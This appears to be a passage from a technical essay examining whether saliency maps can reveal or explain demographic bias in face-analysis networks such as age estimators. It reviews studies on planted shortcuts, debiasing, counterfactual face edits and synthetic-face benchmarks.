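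ResNet-18's last layer averages each channel over the image and multiplies the result by a fixed weight. Standard Grad-CAM, applied just before this step, therefore gives each channel the same relative weight for every face. The maps differ because the channels respond to different places in different pictures, so they do not show that the network used different criteria for the groups. A receding hairline could move the highlighting to the forehead, although Park and He did not test which feature caused the shift.

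Park and He point out that the comparison can't separate sex from age. They call the map analysis exploratory, and their main result came from the labels. Using statistical models of the annotations, they estimated that 75% of women with a mostly youthful, made-up appearance had the "attractive" label, compared with 6% of women whose traits were mostly those of ageing, facial hair and heavier build. For men, the figures were 28% and 10%. The maps would not have revealed this contrast, because they show locations, not the traits annotators favoured.

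Other comparisons share some of these weaknesses. *TrustSkin* (2025) used Grad-CAM on representative faces with light, medium and dark skin to examine an emotion classifier, but compared the maps only qualitatively. *The differences in essential facial areas for impressions* averaged maps over 200 male and 200 female faces for networks that predict impressions such as attractiveness. It tested whether each pixel's average was above zero, correcting for multiple tests, but not whether the average differed between male and female faces. Since standard Grad-CAM has no negative values, almost any area that the maps regularly highlight will pass this test.

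Differences between datasets can also look like differences between races. Nagpal, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning for Face Recognition*, trained one copy of a network on white faces and another on Black faces. The first network's maps covered more of the face, particularly its boundary, while the second's concentrated on the lips and the area above the eyes. However, all the white faces came from the Multi-PIE dataset and all the Black faces came from MORPH.

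On white faces from Multi-PIE, the network trained on white faces recognised 79.2% of matching pairs, compared with 28.9% for the one trained on Black faces, a drop of nearly two-thirds. On white faces from RFW, which neither network had trained on, the corresponding drop was about 22%. The much smaller drop on RFW suggests that some of the Multi-PIE drop came from the collections, although Nagpal and colleagues conclude from the RFW result that race caused the drop in accuracy, not the choice of dataset. If so, the collections could have affected the maps too.

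### Gender or predicted gender

Mape, Lucero and Sy, in *BiasX*, used maps to study mistakes directly. They trained small convolutional networks to classify gender in UTKFace photographs and made maps with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. Software located 468 points on each face, so that the researchers could assign highlighted areas to features such as the lips or chin. They then calculated a score for each feature f:

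B_f = |P_f(women) − P_f(men)|

For each facial feature, BiasX takes the difference between the proportions of misclassified women and misclassified men whose saliency maps highlight it. If the maps highlight the lips for 60% of misclassified women and 45% of misclassified men, the lips score 0.15. The overall BiasX score is the average over all features.

Mape and colleagues trained 45 networks on data ranging from 10% to 90% of one gender to see how the BiasX score responds to unfairness. They compared the score with equalized odds, which is based on differences in error rates. The difference in error rates rose sharply as the data became more unbalanced, but the BiasX score stayed roughly the same. The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.14 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.36).

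The researchers conclude that BiasX captures something error rates miss and is robust to unbalanced data. But the map-based score failed to detect a disparity they had deliberately created. Without separate evidence that a higher BiasX score means more biased behaviour, an auditor can't tell whether the score contains new information about bias.

For correct predictions, their maps most strongly highlighted the chin and lips in women and the nose and eyes in men. For men whom the networks classified as women, the maps most strongly highlighted the lips and chin, as for correctly classified women. The highlighted features may therefore depend partly on the predicted gender, not only on the person's gender, which would confound comparisons between women and men. Differences in predicted age could similarly confound group comparisons in an age audit.

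In another experiment, Mape and colleagues masked one facial feature in the training photographs of only one gender. Masking men's eyes increased the chin's importance by 0.13, and masking women's lips increased the forehead's by 0.16. Beards, fringes and glasses might shift saliency maps in a similar way. However, because only one gender had masks, a network could learn to classify gender from the mask itself.

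### Finding a planted shortcut

Sarridis and colleagues could check their maps better because they introduced the bias themselves. They trained networks to classify CelebA faces by gender or as young or not young, using subsets in which another attribute almost always matched the correct label. In one subset, for example, 99% of women wore lipstick and 99% of men did not. A network could then do well by detecting lipstick, so the lips should rank high among FaceX's 19 regions.

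FaceX gave the planted region an average rank of 2.25 over 12 tests. It did better on the six age classifiers (average rank 1.5) than on the six gender classifiers (average rank 3). For age, it ranked the planted region first when the shortcut was a smile, lipstick, earrings or a necklace, second for blond hair and third for glasses. Its worst result was on a gender classifier with glasses as the shortcut, where it ranked the glasses sixth and the eyes, eyebrows and nose highest.

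When Sarridis and colleagues planted two shortcuts at once, the better-ranked region had an average rank of 1.25 and the other 6.67. The networks may have learned only the easier shortcut, as the researchers suggest, or the maps may have missed the second. So finding one likely cause of an error in an audit doesn't rule out others.

The researchers also deliberately introduced an association between gender and race. FaceX highlighted the skin, and the highest-valued image patches suggested that dark skin influenced the model's predictions.

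These tests compare networks, not demographic groups, but they control for some important confounders. In most of them, the researchers evaluated each network on photographs balanced for both the answer and the planted attribute. FaceX also highlighted the lips without the auditor having to suspect lipstick first. To find the same problem from error rates alone, an auditor would have to think of lipstick, label it in the photographs, and compare the error rates for people with and without it.

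The result was less clear without a planted shortcut. Sarridis and colleagues compared gender classifiers trained on CelebA and on FairFace, which is better balanced by gender and race. The lips ranked first for the CelebA network but thirteenth for the FairFace network. This fits John and colleagues' suspicion that networks trained on celebrity photos use make-up as a cue. But the skin ranked seventh for both networks, and earrings, which are also associated with women in CelebA, ranked higher for the FairFace network.

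### Maps before and after debiasing

If a biased network relies on the wrong feature, making its outputs fairer might also change its saliency maps. Sarridis and colleagues debiased a gender classifier that had learned to associate blond hair with women, and the hair and eyebrows became much less prominent in the map.

Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*, compared several methods. They trained networks to detect smiles in CelebA photographs selected so that smiling was associated with wearing a necktie to varying degrees. They measured fairness as the difference in error rates between people with and without neckties, using test photographs without this association. They also drew a rectangle around the necktie area and calculated its share of each saliency map's total.

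They compared three kinds of debiasing:

- **Threshold adjustment** changes the score at which the network's answer becomes "smiling". It left the maps unchanged.
- **Adversarial fine-tuning** trains the network further to make it harder for a second network to infer the protected attribute. It reduced the importance of the necktie area, but the average maps still looked much like the originals.
- **Concept removal** finds the network's internal representation of neckties and suppresses it. It changed the maps most, and one version almost eliminated the necktie from most of them.

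Most of the methods made the outputs fairer. Concept removal did so without directly aiming for equal error rates, but it also reduced accuracy. Sztukiewicz and colleagues conclude that fairer outputs and less highlighting of protected attributes tend to go together.

The size of the visible change in the maps was a poor guide to the gain in fairness. Concept removal changed the average maps more noticeably, but one of the adversarial methods had the smallest difference in error rates. Because the researchers compared maps before and after debiasing on the same kinds of test photographs, differences between groups of people probably don't explain the changes.

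The clearest limit of this relationship is that threshold adjustment can make error rates more equal without changing a map of the score, because the score stays the same. Similarly, subtracting three years from all of an age regressor's estimates for group A, as in the earlier example, would remove most of the group's error but leave its gradient maps unchanged.

A necktie is also much easier to locate than race or gender, because it occupies one area below the face and a rectangle can enclose most of it. Differences between demographic groups may involve the skin, hair and shape of the entire face, and no rectangle can separate these from the features a network needs to estimate age.

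## Testing an explanation by editing the face

A bright area around the eyes on a saliency map may come from wrinkles, eyelid shape, glasses or make-up. To test one of these traits, an auditor can edit it alone in the photograph and run the network again. This intervention measures the trait's effect on the predicted age, in years. Covering the eyes, as in a deletion test, removes all of these traits at once.

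### From a map to a claim in years

Suppose the group-mean map is brighter around the eyes for women than for men, and the auditor suspects make-up. The suspicion becomes testable in five steps:

1. Write down a claim that the test could prove wrong, such as "removing eye make-up lowers the predicted age by at least one year on average, and by more for women than for men".
2. Remove the make-up from each photograph and leave everything else alone.
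3. Record the change in predicted age for each face.
4. Average the changes for women and men of similar ages.
5. Repeat with a control edit of similar size elsewhere on the face, such as evening out the colour of a patch of cheek.

Few men in most datasets wear eye make-up, so the auditor may need to reverse the edit and add the same make-up to bare faces of both sexes. Here are invented results for 200 women and 200 men in their forties:

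| Edit | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Adding eye make-up | +2.4 years | +1.0 years |
| Control edit on the cheek | +0.9 years | +0.8 years |
| Difference | +1.5 years | +0.2 years |

Make-up changes the network's age estimate by 1.3 years more for women than for men. If the changes for individual faces have a standard deviation of 3 years, the 95% confidence interval for this gap is about 0.7 to 1.9 years. The test can be this precise because it compares estimates for the same face with and without make-up, so the network's usual error on that person largely cancels out.

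As with smiling, make-up could raise women's average estimate more than men's simply because more women wear it. Anyone making the claim should therefore specify whether they mean the network's response to make-up or the total effect on each group.

John and colleagues' make-up check was a small test of this kind, on a gender classifier.

### Editing four faces by hand

In *Explainability Requires Interactivity*, Kirchler, Graf and colleagues (2021) compared saliency maps for an age model with edits of the same faces. The model, from the creators of FairFace, classifies faces into age brackets such as 3–9 and 10–19, so the researchers used a weighted average to convert its probabilities into an age in years, much as DEX does.

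They edited the faces with StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN) that turns lists of numbers into realistic pictures. Software first takes up to two minutes to find a list that reproduces the photograph. The user then replaces the numbers in some of the generator's layers with those of a reference face. To change only the hair, for example, the user picks a reference person of similar age, sex and pose but with different hair. New versions appear almost instantly, each with its prediction.

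The researchers made four kinds of map for each of four faces. Most of the maps were inconclusive, with highlighting spread over the whole image. Guided Grad-CAM arguably concentrated on the forehead and hair in some of them, but this is one of the methods whose maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights. The edits were more informative:

| Edit | Effect on the predicted age |
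|---|---|
| Greying the hair | considerably older |
| Giving a child more hair | considerably older |
| Changing clothing colour and lighting | noticeable |
| Removing glasses | small, with no clear direction |
| Removing facial hair | not consistent |
| Changing skin tone | slightly older in one darkened face, no consistent direction in others |

A map could not have shown the effect of greying, because grey and brown hair cover the same pixels.

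These results come from only four faces, and some edits were made on just one of them, so they are hypotheses to test on more people. Kirchler and colleagues did not report average effects or control edits. Giving the child more hair had the side effect of slightly changing the facial features, as did some changes of skin tone.

The same study shows that a plausible map can mislead. For a network that detects smiles, the maps highlighted the mouth, as most people would expect. Yet closing an open mouth barely reduced the network's confidence for two of the faces. For another face, darkening the skin and hair changed an uncertain prediction to a confident "not smiling", although the edit also enlarged the eyes a little.

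The researchers preferred editing by hand because automatic edits were worse. When they moved a face along a "make-up" direction that software had learned from labelled examples, its shape and expression also changed. A person can reject such an edit, but could also unintentionally reject edits that give an unwelcome result. An auditor should therefore decide which edits to keep before seeing the predictions. Kirchler and colleagues acknowledge that users may still find what they expect.

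### Glasses that add seven years

Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, used an age regressor itself to find candidate edits. They started with a photograph and a reference age, such as 80. One of their two methods describes the face by a list of numbers z and searches for a new list z′ that minimises

(f(x′) − reference age)² + λ × |z′ − z|

Here x′ is the face that a generator produces from z′. The first term moves the prediction towards the reference age, and the second keeps the new face similar to the original. The generator is a diffusion model, which makes pictures by gradually removing noise.

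When the reference age was high, the edited faces gained wrinkles and thinner lips, but many also gained glasses or earrings. For one person with a predicted age of 20, the main change in the edit toward 40 was an added earring. Because so many features changed together, these pictures could not show how much any one of them affected the predicted age.

The researchers therefore tested the effect of glasses separately. They masked the area around the eyes in a sample of celebrity portraits and used an image generator to redraw it with glasses. The predicted age rose by seven years on average, by about five at the least and by eleven in one case. The effect seemed larger for men.

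This test is close to what an auditor needs because it targets one named trait, uses a true age regressor and measures the effect in years. However, the generator also redrew the eyes when it added glasses. Redrawing the same area without glasses would be a good control. The difference between men and women needs to be tested in a larger sample.

Kirchler and colleagues found that glasses had little effect, but they tested this by removing glasses, and they used a different network from Ha and Bender's. Ha and Bender's regressor was trained on IMDB-WIKI, where older people may wear glasses more often. Editing a face tests only the network being used, so the result may not apply to another.

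Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) compared seven age estimators in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* and found that the same small edits affected age estimates for females more than for males.

### Changing only the skin tone

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, investigated why IBM's commercial gender classifier was right about 98.5% of light-skinned women but only 82.5% of dark-skinned women. Their test set contained 1,204 portraits of members of parliament from six countries. They avoided editing faces with GANs because these tend to change several traits at once and learn from unrepresentative celebrity photographs.

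They first separated the brightness of each pixel from its colour. Nearly all the variation in skin type turned out to be in brightness, so they could lighten or darken a face by changing brightness alone. They did this in two ways:

- A shift adds the same amount to every brightness value, so that the most common skin brightness matches a target.
- Optimal transport changes the values as little as possible while making their whole distribution match that of a target skin type. The results look more realistic but take much longer to compute.

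The classifier returns a score from 0 (female) to 1 (male). The table shows the 95% confidence interval for the average change in score, and how many classifications changed.

| Edit | Average change in score | Classifications |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned women, lightened by a shift | −0.013 to 0.015 | 5 of 212 became correct |
| Dark-skinned women, lightened by transport | −0.071 to −0.003 | 9 of 212 became correct |
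| Light-skinned women, darkened by a shift | −0.010 to 0.001 | 0 of 296 became wrong |
| Light-skinned women, darkened by transport | −0.035 to 0.016 | 2 of 296 became wrong |

Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin type alone has a minimal effect. The averages support this, but the nine women whose classifications were corrected by lightening make up about a quarter of the dark-skinned women the classifier had misclassified. Unless lightening also made other classifications wrong, it may have removed a noticeable part of the gap.

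The researchers next suspected that hair explained the gap in accuracy between dark-skinned and light-skinned women. The commercial classifier correctly classified 92% of dark-skinned women with long hair and 75% of those with short hair. But the gap remained when the researchers cropped the hair out of the photographs. In one version of this test, accuracy was about 82% for dark-skinned women and 98% for light-skinned women. They had to use other classifiers for the test, so hair may still have affected the commercial one.

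The same brightness edits would work on an age regressor, with the effect measured in years. A uniform shift preserves the contrast of wrinkles unless some pixels reach pure black or white. Optimal transport can alter that contrast, which an age network may well use, so trying both would be sensible.

### Benchmarks made of synthetic faces

Brightness is unusually easy to change on its own. To vary traits such as hair length, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues generated entire faces in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020). People rated 5,000 faces made by StyleGAN2 for gender, age, skin colour, hair length and other traits. For each trait, the researchers used the ratings to find a direction in the space of numbers that StyleGAN2 turns into faces, along which that trait changes.

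These directions overlapped at first, so shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. The researchers corrected this by making each direction perpendicular to those for the other traits. They then generated 1,000 sets of eight faces, one for each combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance.

Five people rated each trait in each new face, and the researchers treated these ratings, not the intended values, as correct. After removing unrealistic, ambiguous and young faces, they had 5,335 images. They tested two gender classifiers and fitted a regression for the errors of each:

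log odds of an error = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x indicates whether a face has a particular trait, and its β estimates the effect of that trait with the others held constant. Facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age had significant effects, while the effect of skin colour was negligible. Yet on real portraits of parliamentarians, the same classifiers had done worst on dark-skinned women. Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute this contrast to hair, because very few light-skinned women in those portraits had short hair. Muthukumar and colleagues' cropping test is evidence that hair isn't the whole explanation, though they tested different classifiers.

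An auditor could use ordinary regression on predicted ages instead of errors, which would give each coefficient β in years. A synthetic face has no true age, but viewers can still guess how old it looks. If greying the hair raises a network's estimate by six years and viewers' guesses by five, the network responds to grey hair much as people do.

Later benchmarks have mostly concerned face recognition. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) uses 10,200 synthetic faces, arranged in 48,000 pairs, with 555,000 human annotations. *CounterFace* (2024) is another collection for recognition. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) tests a model that links pictures with text, using synthetic faces from the 2023 benchmark that vary in gender, age, race, lighting, viewpoint and expression. An auditor could run such faces through an age regressor to see how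 much lighting or expression changes the estimate.

Results on synthetic faces need checking on real ones. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) describes an experiment that edited skin lightness to test programs that score how appealing an image is. Skin lightness had a large apparent effect on generated faces, with an asymmetry of −0.211, but on real photographs the effect was close to zero and in the opposite direction, at +0.032. The paper attributes the result on generated faces to the way the generator rendered them.

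### Edits that change something else

The main objection to all these tests is that editing one trait often changes others. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that lengthening men's hair sometimes added a beard. Since people had rated facial hair, the regression could adjust for it. The generator also tended to add earrings when it made dark-skinned men look female, but the regression could not adjust for those because nobody had rated them.

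Newer editors that follow written instructions also make changes that were not requested. Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, tested six of them on celebrity portraits. They used an AI model to record eight traits, including hair colour, beard, glasses and head position, before and after each edit, then counted the unrequested changes. They found about 25 per 100 instructions. On one set of portraits, the rate ranged from 14 for the best editor to 64 for the worst. For example, editors often turned the hair brown when asked for a bob cut.

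Almost all the editors made more unrequested changes to men, especially dark-skinned men, and to older people. Some of these changes may have been counted by mistake, because the AI model agreed with human annotators only about 80% of the time. The count also leaves out wrinkles, skin texture and make-up, which may affect an age network's predictions most.

In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in skin tone after giving three image editors 84 portraits and 20 instructions, such as showing the person as a doctor. None of the instructions mentioned skin, but two AI models judged that 62–71% of the results had lighter skin, depending on the editor. The rate was 72–75% for Indian and Black people and 44% for White people. Human raters also found that the effect differed by race, but they saw less lightening overall, with a rating of about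 3.2 on a five-point scale where 3 means no change, compared with 3.6 from the models.

If an edit's side effects differ between groups, they can create a false difference in the results. Suppose adding glasses raises the predicted age by 2 years in two groups, but the editor also smooths the skin, which lowers the prediction by 0.5 years in group A and 1.5 in group B. The edit then seems to add 1.5 years in group A and 0.5 in group B, although the network responds to glasses identically in both. To detect this, the auditor can use the editor to redraw the same area without adding glasses. If the smoothing happens again, the predictions in this control change by −0.5 and −1.5 years, and subtracting these changes from the results with glasses gives 2 years for both groups.

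To measure side effects, Ha and Bender used a face-analysis network to count how many of 40 traits differed between the original and the edited face, and to score whether they still looked like the same person. The search described above changed 3.6 traits on average, while a second method, which edits pixels more directly, changed 2.7. But a second age regressor's predictions matched the first's less closely on the faces from the pixel method. Some of those edits may therefore have exploited quirks of the first network without making the person look much older or younger, which would make them poor tests despite their few visible side effects.

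### Intervening on shortcut regions

Another approach avoids image editors by covering regions of the photograph or changing the network's internal calculations. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*. In their experiment with faces, they trained networks to recognise blond hair, using photographs in which 90% of the blond people were women and 90% of the others were men. Gender was therefore a possible shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

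They compared each audited network's saliency maps with those of two others, one trained for the same task on more balanced data and one trained to recognise gender. They divided the maps into cells, ranked the cells by importance, and removed whatever the balanced network's map could predict. They took any remaining similarity between the audited network's map and the gender network's map as a sign of a shortcut. Swapping the balanced and gender networks gave a second map, which showed the cells relevant to hair colour.

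One average map could hide shortcuts that affect only some photographs, so the researchers sorted the maps into eight recurring patterns. The cells relevant to the task were mostly in the hair, and the shortcut cells were mostly lower down, in the clothing or background. The researchers then covered an eighth of each photograph, choosing the cells in three different ways. These are the results for a convolutional network, where the gap is between the most and least accurately classified of four groups defined by gender and hair colour:

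| Covered cells | Accuracy | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 27.6 points |
| Shortcut cells | 86.2% | 28.8 points |
| Random cells | 84.5% | 38.5 points |
| Task cells | 76.4% | 69.8 points |

Covering the task cells harmed the network's predictions far more than covering random ones, which supports the claim that the network needs them. There was less support for the shortcut claim, because covering those cells should have narrowed the gap if they had caused it, but the gap grew slightly. Achara and colleagues call the masking tests inconclusive, partly because covered photographs may be unlike the training data.

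They also multiplied the network's internal features at each location by

γ = (1 − S) × (1 + T)

S and T range from 0 to 1 and measure how strongly a location is associated with the shortcut and with the task, respectively. A location with S = 1 is ignored, and one with S = 0 and T = 1 counts double. This weighting narrowed the gap by 7.7 points and raised accuracy by 1.6 points. For a transformer, it narrowed the gap by 4.0 points, but the results varied by about that much between separately trained copies.

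The improvement may come from strengthening the hair region rather than from weakening the shortcut. The control, which shuffled the locations, tested only the weakening. An age audit could use the same method with an age network trained on balanced data and a network that predicts race or gender.

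## Whether differences between maps explain differences in treatment

Suppose a network judges people in group B five years too young on average, and its group-mean maps differ around the eyes. An auditor may conclude that the network makes these errors because it uses the eyes differently in group B. This argument has three premises:

1. The maps show what the network uses.
2. A difference between two groups' maps shows that the network uses different things for them.
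3. This difference in use produces the gap in errors.

The conclusion needs all three, and evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

### Places and properties

Even a map that passes the checks described earlier identifies only a region of the face, not which property of that region the network responds to. If the map highlights a cheek, the network may be responding to wrinkles, skin colour, make-up or lighting, and an auditor would draw different conclusions from each. Wrinkles are ordinary evidence of age, while a response to lighting suggests a problem with the photographs. The impossibility theorem also shows that even a large attribution may not indicate how changing the region would affect the estimate.

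*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from age classification. The maps of three faces all highlighted the eyes, so someone comparing only the highlighted regions would have found no difference. Further analysis suggested that the network had placed one person in the 3–7 age group because of large irises and round eyes, and another in the 25–32 group because more of the white of the eye was visible and the eyebrows stood out more. For the third, in the group aged over 60, the main evidence was heavy wrinkles and bags under the eyes.

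Defenders of maps can reply that better maps reduce this problem by narrowing down what the network responds to, but interpreting those maps still depends on a person's judgement. Achtibat and colleagues used a version of LRP that passes relevance back through one channel of the network at a time, so that each channel gets its own map. Software then finds the photographs in which that channel contributed most to a prediction, and a person looks for what they have in common. If they all show creased eyelids, the channel probably responds to creases, but the photographs might also share another feature, such as harsh lighting.

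*Hide and Seek* (2026) scores concepts instead of pixels, and tests this method on networks that could rely to varying degrees on a planted shortcut. On CelebA, the scores for real concepts fell as the networks' accuracy on photographs without the shortcut fell (correlation 0.85). A drop in these scores can therefore show that a network relies less on the listed concepts, but not what it relies on instead.

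### Cues that have no place

Blur, contrast and overall lighting affect the whole photograph. Suppose a network predicts younger ages for blurred faces because blur hides fine wrinkles, and group B's photographs are more often blurred. The maps may highlight the eyes and cheeks in both groups, but no region of the maps would represent blur.

In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to recognise patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists cannot do. The networks distinguished Black patients from others with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a network scores a random Black patient higher than a random patient from the other groups, so guessing gives 0.5.) Five radiologists examined Grad-CAM maps, but the researchers found no region that consistently informed the predictions. When they covered the highlighted regions,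 the AUC stayed above 0.86.

They also divided the X-rays into nine squares and trained new networks with one square removed or only one kept. In distinguishing white patients from others, the networks had an AUC of 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square was removed, and 0.87 or 0.88 with a single square from the top row. Information about race was spread so widely that no map could have shown where it came from. It may be easier to locate in a photograph of a face, although skin tone also covers most of the image.

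Maps can draw an auditor's attention away from blur and brightness, so it may matter that maps don't mark these properties, even though the auditor can measure them directly. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in new photographs. Everyone first saw similar photographs with the network's answers, and half also saw LRP maps.

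The maps helped a little. Participants who saw them were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. The maps also changed what people noticed. Features that a map can mark, such as ears and legs, made up 83.9% of the features mentioned by people who saw maps and 54.6% of those mentioned by people who didn't. Most of the other features mentioned were general properties such as colour, background and image quality.

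Participants were worst at predicting the network's mistakes, the cases an auditor most needs to understand. Across both groups, they correctly predicted 46.9% of the cases where the network wrongly detected an animal and 36.7% of those where it missed one. The study was not designed to compare these cases, so the exact figures are only suggestive.

### Cues that nobody suspects

If the auditor already suspects a cue, a direct test is usually better than a map. Maps would be most valuable for finding cues nobody has thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether maps can find such cues.

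The researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the cue if it assigned more than 85% of other images to that class once the cue was added. They counted a network as normal if this figure was below 10% for every cue.

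They then made maps with plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They used SSIM to compare each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the cue. The table shows the similarity for images with the hospital tag.

| Task and method | Network that relied on the tag | Normal network |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age, gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Bone age, Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
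| Knee arthritis, gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knee arthritis, Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds, gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dog breeds, Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they highlighted it almost as much when the network did not use it, and in one case more. The tag's sharp edges may be part of the reason. An auditor who treated a highlighted tag as proof of a fault would raise many false alarms.

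Blur caused the opposite problem. The maps mostly failed to highlight the blurred background, even when the image contained it and the network relied on it. Their similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35 in these cases.

An auditor who doesn't know the cue may have only ordinary images to examine, so Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two kinds of network on images without the cue. They concluded that the maps did not reliably reveal the problem. For bone age and the tag, the similarity between the two networks' maps was 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation, so an auditor would be unlikely to notice the problem from these maps. With the other methods, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39. This is harder to interpret because the maps clearly differed, but maps from two normal networks might differ just as much.

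The researchers also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed network, on a scale from 1 to 5. For networks that relied on a planted cue, the median was 3 among people who saw SmoothGrad maps and 4 among those who saw only predictions, whether or not the researchers had told them about possible cues. The maps seem to have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the faulty networks. The only group with a median of 2 knew which cues to look for and used TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a concept the user specifies.

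Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that maps may contain information that people fail to see. They trained 100 networks that relied on a planted cue and 100 that did not. Using maps from 70 of each, they trained a classifier to tell which kind of network a map came from, and they tested it on maps from the remaining 30 of each. The images showed simple computer-generated shapes from two collections, dSprites and 3dshapes. With Integrated Gradients, the classifier's accuracy was:

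| Planted cue | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Small square | 79.9% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 99.6% |
| Noise over the whole image | 71.7% | 98.7% |

On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, even for images that lacked the cue and came from unrelated classes. A person could see no obvious sign of the cue in these cases. The maps therefore contained information even about noise, which is not confined to one location.

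Cardozo and colleagues also criticised how the earlier study scored maps. In a test with artificial explanations, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known cues, while ideal heatmaps scored 1. This makes the SSIM figures less certain, but it doesn't affect the results from the 200 participants.

The two studies are compatible because maps can contain signs of an unexpected cue that people don't recognise. However, the classifier learned from 140 networks whose reliance on the cue was already known, while an auditor usually has one network and doesn't know the cue. To use this approach for blur, the auditor could train many age regressors with and without an association between blur and age. That would take far more computation than making maps, and the auditor would already need to suspect blur. Someone who wants to hide a cue can also alter a network's maps without changing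 its predictions, and Adebayo and colleagues note that explanations are easy to manipulate.

### From different maps to different use

Even if each map is faithful, a difference between group maps may come from confounders such as age or image quality. Matching the photographs on these confounders helps, but only for the ones the auditor knows about. Comparing different networks on the same photographs is a stronger defence, because differences between the people shown can't produce the result.

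Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, did this with CelebA faces. They audited a hair-colour classifier they had trained on 10,000 photographs, including only 25 of blond men and 25 of women without blond hair. Their method was the predecessor of the method described earlier for finding shortcut regions, and it also uses a balanced network and a gender network for comparison.

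This version gives each network a single ranking of regions for the whole test set. After controlling for the balanced network's ranking, the researchers found a correlation of 0.96 to 0.97 between the rankings of the biased classifier and the gender network with ResNet-50. This suggests that the two networks emphasised the same regions. When the researchers added more blond men and more women without blond hair to the training data, the correlation fell and eventually became negative. The regions that contributed most to the correlation also shifted from the lower face towards the hair.

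This is better evidence of a difference in use than two group-mean maps would be. It also tests more than whether a network contains information about gender. A simple classifier could recover gender from the balanced network's internal features almost as well as from the biased network's (AUC 0.972 against 0.982), although the balanced network treated the groups much more equally. Similarly, Banerjee and colleagues could predict race from the features of a network trained to detect disease, but this doesn't show that race affected the network's diagnoses.

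Using the method to audit age predictions would require a reference network trained on balanced data, and even that network may rely on shortcuts. The method was designed for yes-or-no labels, so it would also need adapting to age in years. It compares locations in the image, so it can't distinguish a response to lipstick from a response to the shape of the lips.

### Two constructed regressors

Even if the maps are perfectly faithful and the auditor has accounted for every confounder, the maps may not explain the errors, as two simple regressors show.

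In the first, the network predicts age from a wrinkle score e:

predicted age = 20 + 40e

The network's predictions are correct for group A. But people in group B develop wrinkles later, so their true ages are 25 + 40e, and the network underestimates all of them by five years. For example, when e = 0.5, it predicts 40 for a person in either group, but the person in group B is 45. The gradient is 40 for both people, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of e = 0 attributes 20 years to wrinkles for both, so their maps are identical despite the error for group B.

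The maps can't show the error because they depend only on the network and the photograph. If group B's recorded dates of birth changed by five years, the error would disappear and every map would stay the same. Fu and Damer found nearly identical maps across groups despite unequal error rates, which is compatible with this kind of explanation.

Comparing the maps of people of the same true age shows the gap in predictions but doesn't explain it. A 45-year-old in group A has e = 0.625, so Integrated Gradients attributes 25 years to wrinkles, compared with 20 for a 45-year-old in group B. The gradients are still equal, and the attributions differ by five years only because the predictions do.

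Matching maps can still be useful. If they are faithful, they suggest that the auditor should check how wrinkles relate to true age in each group rather than keep looking for a region the network treats differently. That check requires data on age and wrinkles, which more maps would not provide.

The second regressor also uses a score s for age spots:

predicted age = 20 + 40 × max(e, s)

This time the formula gives everyone's true age. Wrinkles appear before age spots in group A and after them in group B. A person in group A with e = 0.6 and s = 0.3 gets an estimate of 44, and so does a person in group B with e = 0.3 and s = 0.6. The gradient map highlights only wrinkles for one person and only age spots for the other.

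| Regressor | Gradients in group A | Gradients in group B | Error in group A | Error in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 + 40e | wrinkles 40 | wrinkles 40 | 0 | −5 years |
| 20 + 40 × max(e, s) | wrinkles 40, spots 0 | wrinkles 0, spots 40 | 0 | 0 |

Here the maps for the two groups differ almost completely, but the network estimates age correctly for both. Making the maps alike could cause harm. If a developer forced the second network to use only wrinkles, its estimate for the person in group B would fall to 32, which is 12 years too low.

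Defenders can fairly reply that the difference between the maps still indicates a possible problem. If concealer lowers the age-spot score to 0.2, the estimate for the person in group B falls from 44 to 32, while the estimate for the person in group A stays at 44. An auditor could correctly infer from the maps that covering age spots would affect the groups differently, but should test that prediction on altered photographs.

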